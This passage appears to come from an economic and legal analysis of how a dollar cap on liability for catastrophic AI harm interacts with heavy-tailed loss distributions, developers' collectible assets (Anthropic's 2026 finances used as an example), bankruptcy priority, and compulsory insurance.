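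*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects tail-index estimates for many other hazards. The Hill method, a common way to obtain them, divides each of the largest losses by the smallest of that group, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal. With an index of 0.74, losses above a threshold have a geometric mean of about 3.9 times the threshold, compared with about 1.9 times for an index of 1.5.

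| Hazard | Tail index | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber events with several victims, by weighted victims | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Epidemics, by deaths | 0.62 | Cirillo and Taleb |
| Epidemics, by intensity | 0.71 | Marani and colleagues |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Windstorm losses | about 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
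| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 | Chen and Wang |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |

Banks' operational losses, from fraud, failed systems and similar mishaps, are useful because they fall on single firms. The index was below 1 in six of eight business lines, but significantly below 1 in only two. The table also over-represents heavy tails, because Chen and Wang were looking for examples of infinite averages. They mention that a standard Swiss document on insurers' solvency assigns most major lines of damage insurance an index between 1 and 2.

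### Infinite averages and the maximum harm

Most of the indices in the table are below 1, which makes average harm infinite unless something limits the harm. No real disaster can do infinite damage, but Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the losses better, and because an average of past losses may never settle down as new extremes arrive. They say an analyst can impose a maximum or a thinner tail, but the results may then depend on that choice or be misleading.

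Cirillo and Taleb impose a maximum of 7.7 billion deaths, the world's population in 2020. They stretch the death tolls with a logarithmic formula that leaves ordinary epidemics almost unchanged but would turn a toll of 7.7 billion into infinity. They then fit the power law to the stretched numbers and convert the result back. This gives an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above their threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

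Marani and colleagues avoid the problem by studying intensity, the rate at which deaths occur, which has no fixed upper limit because the same number of deaths can occur in a shorter time. Using intensity doesn't help with liability, since a court awards damages for total harm.

The stretching method can replace the simpler rule of counting all harm above M as M. With an index of 0.74 and a maximum of $100 trillion, it lowers average harm in the illustrative case from $13.7 billion to about $12.3 billion. Harm beyond assets falls only from 85% to 84%. Moving the maximum has a much larger effect:

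| Maximum harm (index 0.74) | Harm beyond assets | Share of liability removed | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 48% | 51% | 27% |
| $10 trillion | 72% | 51% | 14% |
| $100 trillion | 85% | 51% | 7.6% |
| $1,000 trillion | 92% | 51% | 4.2% |

A maximum of $1 trillion looks low for physical damage and disruption, because Trout and colleagues put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States alone at about $20 trillion in 2026 dollars. But M is the maximum harm for which a developer is legally liable, which could be much less than the worst harm an AI system could do. Anyone who uses a high maximum to show that a cap hardly matters needs to explain why a court would attribute that much damage to one developer.

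### Power law or lognormal

The main alternative to a power law is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of harm follows a bell curve, so the tail thins gradually and the average is always finite. The two distributions can look almost identical over the range that a small data set covers.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a lognormal fit the same 72 epidemics well. Data simulated from his lognormal also passed the graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. A power law described the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but its index kept rising as he raised the threshold, from 0.344 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths to a higher value for those above 350,000. A lognormal produces this kind of rise, whereas a true power law would have a stable index.

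A lognormal distribution has a finite average, but that average can depend heavily on the choice of a maximum. Corral's parameters imply an average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the record. More than half of that 25 million comes from impossible epidemics that would kill over 7.7 billion people.

The cyber data don't settle the question either. In Henderson and colleagues' resampled data, both a lognormal and a power law with a cut-off fitted slightly better on average than a pure power law, but the differences were not statistically significant. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. Their 0.74 is therefore more suitable as an example of a heavy tail consistent with the evidence than as a best estimate.

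The choice of distribution affects harm beyond the developer's assets more than the share of liability the cap removes. In the illustrative case, a power law of index 0.74 puts 3.3% of events above $10 billion. So does the upper half of a lognormal whose median is the $100 million minimum, if its spread is chosen to match. With the lognormal, the cap removes 30% of expected liability instead of 51%, and harm beyond assets drops from 85% to 8%. The cap limits payments equally often under both distributions, but the lognormal gives much less weight to disasters too large for the developer to pay for.

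### Building the tail from scenarios

Borrowed data can miss harms that are specific to AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses Taleb's term "the Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating the worst past event as the worst possible one. In the paper's remedy, a team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, separate insurance underwriters estimate the catastrophe's probability and cost, and an agency publishes the results. The team then writes another story.

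Carpenter and colleagues base their approach on a US government exercise in which terrorism insurers estimate what they would lose in a specific attack. The exercise specifies a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, and the wind direction. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues sketch a terrorist who uses a model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people then ride. This detail gives underwriters specific losses to count. It also lets a lawyer consider whether the model's developer would be liable, which cannot be determined from a tail index.

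A finished set of scenarios is a lottery like the one in the first section, so we can calculate L(d) from it directly, without fitting a curve. The figures below are invented and are for a developer with $100 billion in assets.

| Cost of scenario | Frequency | Expected harm per year | Expected liability without a cap | With a $10 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Once in 20 years | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
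| $30 billion | Once in 200 years | $150 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | Once in 5,000 years | $200 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Total | | $450 million | $270 million | $152 million |

The cap removes 44% of expected liability, and 40% of expected harm lies beyond the developer's assets. If the correct estimate for the worst scenario is once in 500 years, instead of the underwriters' figure, those percentages rise to 62% and 80%. The worst scenario has never happened, so nobody can check the estimate against experience, and a tenfold error seems quite possible.

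Errors about cost cause a different problem. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors average out to zero, which leaves the expected loss unchanged, but a cap prevents the errors from cancelling. If a scenario is equally likely to cost $5 billion or $15 billion, its average cost is $10 billion, so a $10 billion cap appears not to reduce what the developer pays. But with the cap, the developer would pay either $5 billion or $10 billion, an average of $7.5 billion. Underwriters should therefore give a range of costs for each scenario, not only a best estimate.

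The method also does not cover disasters nobody has imagined, and its model assumes from the start that the average loss is finite. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have worked through many scenarios may underestimate the risk from those they missed. They also consider the opposite error, in which anxious experts exaggerate a frightening scenario and a regulator delays useful technology as a result.

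### Reasons to expect a thinner tail

Henderson and colleagues think their estimate may be too pessimistic, because people respond to a disaster while it is happening. As news of the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, uninfected companies switched off their computers. Many forecasts of COVID-19 infections were too high because they ignored changes in behaviour. There is also some evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger.

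This argument is weaker against a tail index estimated from real events, because the recorded losses already reflect whatever people did to contain them. Responses would make the tail thinner than the estimate only if they worked better in disasters larger than those on record. Some responses also increase losses. Trout and colleagues describe how an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI.

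Physical limits also prevent a power law from holding for arbitrarily large harms. An attack, for example, can disable only the computers that exist. But, like the maximum M, such a limit changes the share of liability removed only if it starts to thin the tail at harms smaller than the developer's assets.

The modest losses so far are weaker evidence against a heavy tail than they appear. Suppose someone gives equal odds to tail indices of 0.74 (the heavier tail) and 1.5, then learns only that twenty accidents each did at least $100 million of damage and none exceeded $10 billion. This record would have a 51% chance under the heavier tail and a 98% chance under the lighter one, so the probability of the heavier tail should fall from 50% to 34%. In the illustrative case, that lowers the share of liability removed only from 45% to 41%, and harm beyond assets from 83% to 82%. The actual record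 is weaker evidence than this, because AI has not yet caused twenty accidents of that size.

The legal argument for a thinner tail is more persuasive, because X includes only harm for which the developer is liable. Trout and colleagues note that some AI incident databases include diffuse harms to society that nobody could litigate. Xu and colleagues discount their prices similarly, multiplying the expected insured loss by a factor for how clearly an agent's actions caused the loss.

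If liability becomes less likely as harm grows, the tail of X is thinner than the tail of all AI harm. Suppose every tenfold increase in harm halves the chance that a court would hold the developer liable. This raises the tail index by log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, from 0.74 to 1.04. The cap then removes 26% of expected liability instead of 51%, and the share of harm beyond assets falls from 85% to 39%. The adjustment could also go the other way, because victims of small accidents often have little reason to sue, whereas a disaster would attract lawyers and investigators.

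### Averaging over tail indices

The evidence is consistent with tail indices well below 1 and well above it. Using a single index from the middle of that range underestimates expected loss, as Taleb (2016) shows in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*. A decrease in the index raises average harm more than an equal increase lowers it, so uncertainty about the index raises the average.

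The same is true of payments with a limit. The probability of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, which is convex in α, so its average over two possible indices is higher than its value at the average index. L(d) is the area under the exceedance curve, so it is higher too. The proportional gap widens as x increases, so using the average index understates the layer that a cap removes by a larger proportion than the losses below the cap.

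If the tail index is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.74, its average is 1.12. At that average, an event has a 0.04% chance of exceeding $100 billion. Averaging the probabilities under the two indices instead gives 0.3%, about seven times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the heavier tail, with index 0.74. Taleb's earlier note, *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012), gives the limiting case, in which the lowest possible index determines the probability of sufficiently large losses, however unlikely that index is.

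Averaging the dollar amounts for the two indices, as in the previous section, gives an expected payment of $635 million with the cap and $1.16 billion without it, and expected harm of $6.99 billion. The cap removes 45% of expected liability, and 83% of expected harm lies beyond the developer's assets. Averaging the indices instead would have given 20% and 26%.

| Probability that the index is 0.74 and not 1.5 | Share of liability removed | Harm beyond assets | Share of liability removed at the average index | Harm beyond assets at the average index |
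|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 25% | 71% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 83% | 20% | 26% |

These weights assume that accidents are equally frequent under both indices. If accidents were rarer under the heavier tail, its dollar amounts would need proportionally less weight.

A small probability of a heavier tail has a much larger effect on the share of expected harm that exceeds the developer's assets than on the share of expected liability that the cap removes. At a 10% probability, 71% of expected harm is beyond what the developer could pay, and the cap removes a quarter of its expected liability. At a 50% probability, harm beyond assets rises to 83%, and the same cap removes nearly half of expected liability.

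## Choosing the asset figure and the cap

Unlike in the illustrative case, a real developer's asset figure depends heavily on how one measures it. In November 2026, published figures for Anthropic's assets ranged from $147 billion to more than $2 trillion. The cap is hard to choose because AI laws and bills contain many numbers, most of which don't limit what victims can recover.

### Cash, book equity and market value

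Victims can most easily reach a company's cash and the investments it can sell within days. Anthropic is a useful example because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September. That total includes an unused credit line, which may not be worth much after a disaster, since a lender can be reluctant to advance money to a company facing a ruinous judgment.

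The share sale then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company set its final price, lists existing shareholders as the sellers of about 3% of the shares. Adding the company's 97% of the proceeds gives Anthropic roughly $225 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever it has spent since September.

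Book equity is the accounting value of everything a company owns minus everything it owes. Unlike cash, it includes buildings and computer chips and subtracts debts. But accounts leave out much of what makes an AI company valuable. Trout observes that the assets of AI startups are mostly intangibles, such as algorithms and brands, or the knowledge of their staff. Creditors cannot seize an employee's knowledge, and California does not enforce the non-compete clauses that would stop employees from leaving for a rival.

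Book equity can also change for reasons unrelated to a company's ability to pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion. The difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company had to revalue the notes because its stock had gone up. This made Anthropic appear to owe more, but it would never have to repay that debt in cash if the investors took shares instead.

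A company's market value, the total price of its shares, includes the profits that investors expect in future. It matters because a company can sell new shares to pay a judgment. Investors will buy them only if they expect the company, after paying, to be worth at least what they put in. The most a company can raise this way is therefore its value after the disaster, which could be far below its value the day before.

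Even without a disaster, market value is unstable.

| Measure of Anthropic's assets | Amount |
|---|---|
| Liquidity, end of September 2026 | $146.6 billion |
| Liquidity plus proceeds of the share sale | about $225 billion |
| Valuation in a private funding round, late May | $965 billion |
| Market value at the offer price, 18 November | $1.5 trillion |
| Market value at the start of trading, 19 November | over $2 trillion |
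| Market value at the close, 19 November | about $1.75 trillion |

The May valuation comes from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and the offer price of $83 a share comes from Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Although nothing went wrong that day, Anthropic lost about $260 billion of market value between the opening and the close, more than all the cash it held.

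### What other creditors take

A developer that cannot pay its victims usually has other debts too. Lenders who took specific property as security collect first from that property, so a data centre adds to collectible assets only what it is worth beyond the loan that financed it. Accident victims have no such security. In an American bankruptcy, they generally share what remains with the other unsecured creditors, each in proportion to its claim. If S is the value of the remaining assets and U is what the developer owes to other unsecured creditors, victims with a judgment of X receive

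S × X/(X + U)

once X + U is more than S. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of assets that no lender has a prior claim on, and $60 billion of other unsecured debts.

| Judgment | Victims receive | Other creditors receive | Owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| $40 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| $100 billion | $62.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $40 billion |
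| $1 trillion | $94.3 billion | $5.7 billion | $40 billion |

The owners can lose no more than $40 billion, the developer's assets minus its debts. Victims with larger judgments collect more than that, but they leave less for the other creditors. A figure close to $100 billion is therefore better for estimating how much victims would recover after a very large disaster. For deterrence, $40 billion is usually the better figure, because a company's managers answer to its owners. Lenders who foresaw the risk might charge a careless developer more interest, but only if they knew how careless it was.

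Anthropic's largest obligations are promises to buy computing power. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over the next two decades, six times its liquidity in September. A bankrupt company can abandon such contracts, but its suppliers can then claim damages for the breach, competing with the victims for its assets. The suppliers' damages would probably be much less than $895 billion, because they could rent the computers to someone else. The damages would be larger if the disaster had also reduced demand for AI.

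### Assets that shrink as harm grows

A disaster can reduce a developer's assets before any court awards damages. Customers may leave, regulators may order the model withdrawn, and investors may refuse to provide more money. The formula L(A) treats A as fixed, so it overstates expected liability if large disasters leave the developer with less.

Suppose that a developer has $100 billion of assets, but any accident that does more than $50 billion of harm reduces them to $50 billion. The developer can pay in full for accidents of up to $50 billion. For all larger accidents it pays $50 billion. Its expected payment per event is therefore L($50 billion), even though it has twice that amount on the day before the accident. With the $100 million minimum harm and $10 billion cap of the illustrative case, the results are:

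| Tail index (α) | Expected payment, assets fixed at $100 billion | Expected payment, assets fall to $50 billion | Share of liability removed, fixed assets | Share of liability removed, falling assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $294 million | $291 million | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| 1 | $791 million | $721 million | 29% | 22% |
| 0.74 | $2.03 billion | $1.65 billion | 51% | 40% |

Using the asset figure from before the disaster overstates how much deterrence a cap removes, especially when the tail is heavy. The developer's owners lose the other $50 billion with or without the cap, and their fear of losing future profits gives them a separate reason to avoid the accident.

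If a developer's assets keep falling as harm grows, no single value of A is right, and it is easier to use scenarios with an asset figure for each. In the earlier set of three scenarios, the worst one cost $1 trillion and occurred once in 5,000 years, and a developer with $100 billion of assets had an expected payment of $20 million a year for it. If that disaster would leave the developer with only $30 billion, the expected payment falls to $6 million a year, and the share of total liability that a $10 billion cap removes falls from 44% to 41%. If it would leave less than $10 billion, the cap would not affect the payment in that scenario.

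### Which developers could pay $20 billion

In December 2025, Trout asked which frontier developers would be judgment-proof if a court held them liable for about $20 billion, an amount he thought insurers could cover. He considered insolvency extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. He put each company's net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and its market value in the low trillions. He thought many of the startups would probably go bankrupt, leaving victims only partly compensated.

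| Developer | Trout's figures | His assessment for $20 billion | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets in the hundreds of billions | Could pay | Google held more cash than Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Valuation of $60 billion, annualized revenue of about $2 billion | Probably judgment-proof, unless it could raise more money | Market value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price, revenue of $17 billion in one quarter |
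| OpenAI | Valuation of $300 billion, revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 | Uncertain | Valuation below $965 billion in May 2026 |
| xAI | Valuation of $80 billion, annualized revenue of $100 million | Less likely to be judgment-proof than the other startups | Now part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June 2026 |
| Imbue, Mistral, Cohere, Scale AI | Annualized revenue from under $10 million to about $0.9 billion | Probably judgment-proof | |

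Trout's figures for Anthropic are the most out of date. The offer price in November valued the company at 25 times what he reported. A $20 billion judgment would take about 14% of its September liquidity, so Anthropic could now pay it without selling shares. This fits his warning that the startups' fortunes were volatile, and that each would probably end up either "very judgment-proof or not at all".

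The valuation Trout gives for OpenAI dates from March 2025. Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time in May 2026. That puts an upper limit on OpenAI's value at the time but is weak evidence of how much cash it had. Trout thought OpenAI could not pay $20 billion from cash and might have to ask its investors for more money. If they tried to sell their shares instead, he wrote, the company could soon be bankrupt.

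For the diversified companies, the conclusion is more reliable than the asset figures behind it. Williams (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Google was one of only two companies outside banking that held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Trout refers to the companies' net assets, but the pages he cites track total assets, before deducting debts. The difference is unlikely to matter for a $20 billion judgment, though it could for one of $500 billion.

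Ownership complicates two of these assessments. Trout counts Elon Musk's wealth, then about $374 billion, in xAI's favour. But shareholders generally don't have to pay a company's debts, so Musk's fortune should count only to the extent that he would choose to contribute it. The same principle can protect a large corporation from a subsidiary's debts. If a court held only the subsidiary liable for a disaster, the right value for A could be the subsidiary's assets rather than the whole group's.

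The ability to pay a $20 billion judgment is weak evidence that a company could pay for a larger disaster. A $1 trillion judgment is more than four times Anthropic's liquidity and share proceeds combined. Anthropic could pay it only if the company were still worth that much afterwards.

### Caps on damages, limits on penalties, and thresholds

A developer pays civil penalties to the state for breaking a rule, so a limit on those penalties is not a cap on damages. A threshold is not a cap either, because it only determines when a law applies.

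Schwarcz and Wolff report that California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, limits financial penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This limit does not cap what victims can recover. Using it as c would wrongly imply that, at a tail index of 1, California had cut the expected payment per event of a developer with $50 billion of assets from $721 million to $1 million, a reduction of 99.9%. SB 53 does not focus on liability. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that put more emphasis on it.

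The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, also has thresholds. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for an event that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does at least $1 billion of property damage. It would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The institute's summary lists no cap on damages. Attorneys general could also seek civil penalties, which would increase what the developer pays without compensating the victims.

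Other provisions of the model bill would also affect what a developer pays. All the frontier developers in a model's chain of development would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. Suppose a startup with $1 billion builds a frontier model on one from a company with $500 billion, and the result causes $100 billion of harm. Victims could recover everything from the richer company, which could then ask the startup for a contribution but would get little. The richer company's expected liability therefore includes harm caused mostly by the startup. The bill would also void contracts that make other businesses reimburse a frontier developer. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm.

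Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A cap would remove the same share of expected liability as it does now if such a law helped victims equally after accidents of every size, but a larger share if the law mainly helped victims of large disasters. The day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

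Senators from both parties were also negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes its terms from a Reuters report. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. The draft would also override state AI laws, and doing so could affect liability more than a cap would. A federal law that barred claims under state law without replacing them would have the same effect on those claims as a cap of zero.

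Even where AI laws set no limits, general tort law can, as in the several American states that limit punitive damages or compensation for pain and suffering. These limits usually apply to each victim or lawsuit, so the total still rises with the number of victims. If each family could recover at most $1 million, a disaster with 10,000 deaths could cost the developer $10 billion, and one with a million deaths could cost $1 trillion. These limits reduce X but do not cap it at a fixed amount, so an analyst should adjust the harm distribution for them and leave c unchanged.

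### Specifying a cap

A law that caps liability per event has to define an event as well as set a dollar figure. Suppose a fault in one model costs each of 1,000 businesses $100 million. If this counts as one event, a developer with a $20 billion cap pays $20 billion. If it counts as 1,000 events, none reaches the cap, and the developer owes the full $100 billion.

Insurers already have to decide which claims to count together. In an example from Trout, a technology company has a policy that pays at most $5 million per claim. A data breach affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits, but the insurer treats the breach as one occurrence and pays no more than $5 million in total. The thresholds in the Future of Life Institute's bill apply to the harm from one event or over any 12-month period. A cap on all harm in a year would remove more liability than a cap of the same size on each event,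 because several medium-sized accidents could reach it together.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether the cap applies to each company separately or to everyone responsible combined. If two developers share a $20 billion cap, victims can recover at most $20 billion, rather than the $40 billion possible with separate caps, and each developer may expect to pay less.

Finally, a cap applies only where the legislature has authority. If a computer worm does $100 billion of damage in a country with a $20 billion cap and $100 billion in countries without one, the developer could owe $120 billion. Using $20 billion as c would greatly overstate the liability removed if the foreign victims could enforce their judgments.

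### Two developers and two caps

This example shows how the cap and assets interact. One developer has $50 billion of collectible assets left after a disaster, and another has $500 billion. Each faces a cap of $20 billion, the amount in Trout's solvency test, and then one of $200 billion, the level he discussed in his 2024 article. The minimum harm is still $100 million. The Pareto formula gives the following average payments per event.

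| Payment limit | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $286 million | $630 million | $1.24 billion |
| $50 billion | $291 million | $721 million | $1.65 billion |
| $200 billion | $296 million | $860 million | $2.49 billion |
| $500 billion | $297 million | $952 million | $3.24 billion |

Comparing rows gives the share of liability removed.

| Cap | Collectible assets | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.74 |
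|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $50 billion | 1.8% | 13% | 25% |
| $20 billion | $500 billion | 3.8% | 34% | 62% |
| $200 billion | $50 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $200 billion | $500 billion | 0.6% | 10% | 23% |

Both caps remove more from the richer developer at every index, as did the earlier $10 billion cap. If indices of 1.5 and 0.74 are equally likely, and accidents are equally frequent under both, averaging the dollar amounts gives a reduction of 21% for the poorer developer and 57% for the richer one.

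The pattern is the same as a share of total expected harm. With an index of 0.74 and a maximum harm of $100 trillion, the $20 billion cap removes liability equal to 3% of expected harm for the poorer developer and 15% for the richer one. A uniform cap therefore weakens deterrence most for the firms best able to pay, which liability would otherwise deter most effectively.

A defender of the cap could reply that it treats competitors equally. Without it, insolvency gives the poorer developer an advantage. At an index of 0.74, its expected liability is about half its rival's for the same risk. The $20 billion cap removes this advantage by reducing what both developers pay, with a larger reduction for the richer one. That may be fairer to the richer developer, but it leaves both with less reason to prevent large disasters.

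A cap set as a percentage of each developer's assets would affect developers more evenly. In the table, a 40% cap is $20 billion for a developer with $50 billion in assets and $200 billion for one with $500 billion. At an index of 0.74, these caps remove 25% and 23% of expected liability. But a percentage cap would give developers a reason to put their riskiest models in subsidiaries with few assets, and a court would have to value the company in the middle of a crisis.

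The Future of Life Institute's bill sets a property damage threshold of $1 billion. Counting only accidents that do at least that much damage would raise the shares in the table, as a higher minimum did in the illustrative case. At an index of 1, the share of expected liability removed by the $20 billion cap would rise from 13% to 19% for the poorer developer and from 34% to 45% for the richer one.

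### A $20 billion cap applied to Anthropic

To show how much the choice of asset figure matters for an actual company, the next table applies the same formula to four possible values of Anthropic's collectible assets, with a hypothetical $20 billion cap. The $750 billion figure assumes that a disaster would halve the company's value at the offer price, the same proportion as in Baker's example of an $800 billion company. The harm distributions are still illustrations, not estimates of the risk from Anthropic's models.

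| Collectible assets | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $147 billion (liquidity in September) | 3.0% | 24% | 45% |
| $225 billion (with share proceeds) | 3.4% | 28% | 52% |
| $750 billion (half the value at the offer price) | 4.0% | 37% | 66% |
| $1.5 trillion (value at the offer price) | 4.2% | 41% | 72% |

A tenfold difference in assets changes the result much less than the tail index does. At an index of 1.5, all four asset figures lead to the same conclusion, that the cap removes little deterrence. With a heavier tail, the cap removes a large part of expected liability under all four, although removing 45% could still affect safety spending quite differently from removing 72%.

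The growth of these companies is a further problem for any cap set in dollars, because the cap removes a larger share of their expected liability as they grow. Suppose a legislature had adopted a $50 billion cap in early 2025, when Anthropic's valuation was about $60 billion. If A is the whole valuation and the index is 0.74, the cap would have removed 5% of the company's expected liability. At the November 2026 offer price, it would have removed 62%.

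## How compulsory insurance and multiplied damages change the result

A $200 billion cap doesn't affect a developer with $50 billion of collectible assets unless the law also makes the developer buy insurance up to the cap. Victims of a very large disaster could then collect $200 billion from the developer and its insurer together, and the payment limit rises from L($50 billion) to L($200 billion) in the calculation. With the same harm distributions as before, the average payment per event becomes:

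| Tail index (α) | $50 billion of assets, no insurance | Insured up to a $200 billion cap | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $291 million | $296 million | 1.5% |
| 1 | $721 million | $860 million | 19% |
| 0.74 | $1.65 billion | $2.49 billion | 51% |

At an index of 0.74, the same cap lowers the expected liability of the developer with $500 billion by 23%, also to $2.49 billion. If the two developers have accidents equally often, their combined liability rises by only 2%, so the main effect is that the poorer developer pays as much for its risks as the richer one.

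### Trout's proposal

In 2024, Trout proposed a package of this kind for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure).

A developer would be strictly liable for these events. It could still argue that a victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it, but would lose most other defenses. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses that use its models. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent such disasters more cheaply than anyone else. Exclusive liability also keeps insurers from owing money under many companies' policies for the same disaster, so they can offer the developer more cover.

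The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the model bill described earlier, targets developers for a similar reason. Its findings state that no single victim or downstream business could absorb or insure harm on this scale. But the bill makes all the frontier developers in a model's chain of development liable together, while Trout would choose one.

The cap is meant to make the liability insurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among six criteria for an insurable risk. A policy limit bounds what an insurer can lose on one policy, so insurance is possible without a cap on damages. But a law that requires developers to insure their whole liability needs a cap, because no insurer sells unlimited cover.

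Trout gives several reasons for making the insurance compulsory. Developers can't pay for the worst disasters. The most successful developers may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium replaces an uncertain future bill with a definite one now. If insurance were optional, the riskiest developers would be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone else. He also expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because they would have to pool their money to offer this cover and so would not compete with one another.

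### When premiums respond to care

Insurance moves the cost of an accident from the developer to the insurer. It deters carelessness only if careless developers pay higher premiums.

Suppose the developer with $50 billion has an accident once in a hundred years on average, and a precaution would halve that rate. The next table shows how much the precaution saves the developer each year at an index of 0.74, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit.

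| Insurance up to $200 billion | Premium fully reflects care | Premium ignores care |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Insurer pays from the first dollar | $12.5 million | $0 |
| Insurer pays only after the developer's assets run out | $12.5 million | $8.3 million |

If the insurer pays from the first dollar and the premium doesn't depend on how careful the developer is, insurance removes the incentive that liability created. Compulsory insurance of this kind strengthens the incentive only if the premium reflects more than 66% of any reduction in risk. That threshold is L(A)/L(c), and it rises as the tail gets thinner, to 84% at a tail index of 1 and 98% at 1.5. With a thin tail, the developer could have paid for nearly all the harm itself, so insurance can add little to its incentive but can still weaken it.

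A policy that covers only losses beyond the developer's assets avoids this problem. Weil prefers that design, according to Trout. But the developer must lose everything before the insurer pays, so the policy does less to keep a company in business after an accident.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that premiums will reflect how much care a company takes, because cyber insurers tried to reward good security for more than two decades and largely failed. The insurers' long questionnaires missed how companies had set up their safeguards, so insurers based most premiums on revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record what had gone wrong. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, many customers' premiums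 doubled or tripled.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers. Companies can legally leave many AI incidents unreported, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and few insurers employ people who could audit a frontier model. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and visible enough to produce good data. For other AI risks, they fear insurers will help developers avoid lawsuits without making their systems safer.

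Trout accepts that pricing will be difficult but argues that a premium based on the size of a company's operations still discourages activity, even if it doesn't discourage carelessness, because a developer that doubled its deployments would pay more. Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. He adds that strict liability leaves less room for legal maneuvering than negligence does, because under negligence an insurer can limit claims by keeping industry standards low.

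Trout's evidence from cyber insurance concerns total losses. Claims came to 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, so insurers had collected enough to cover both. That doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff, because an insurer can collect the right total while charging careful and careless customers the same. Trout acknowledges that we can learn little from his figures about how insurers price individual policies.

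### How much cover insurers could sell

A $200 billion policy is far larger than any on the market. In December 2025, Trout put the largest property and liability policies in the low billions of dollars and estimated that a company could reach $20 billion at most by combining several. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gave a figure of about $10 billion.

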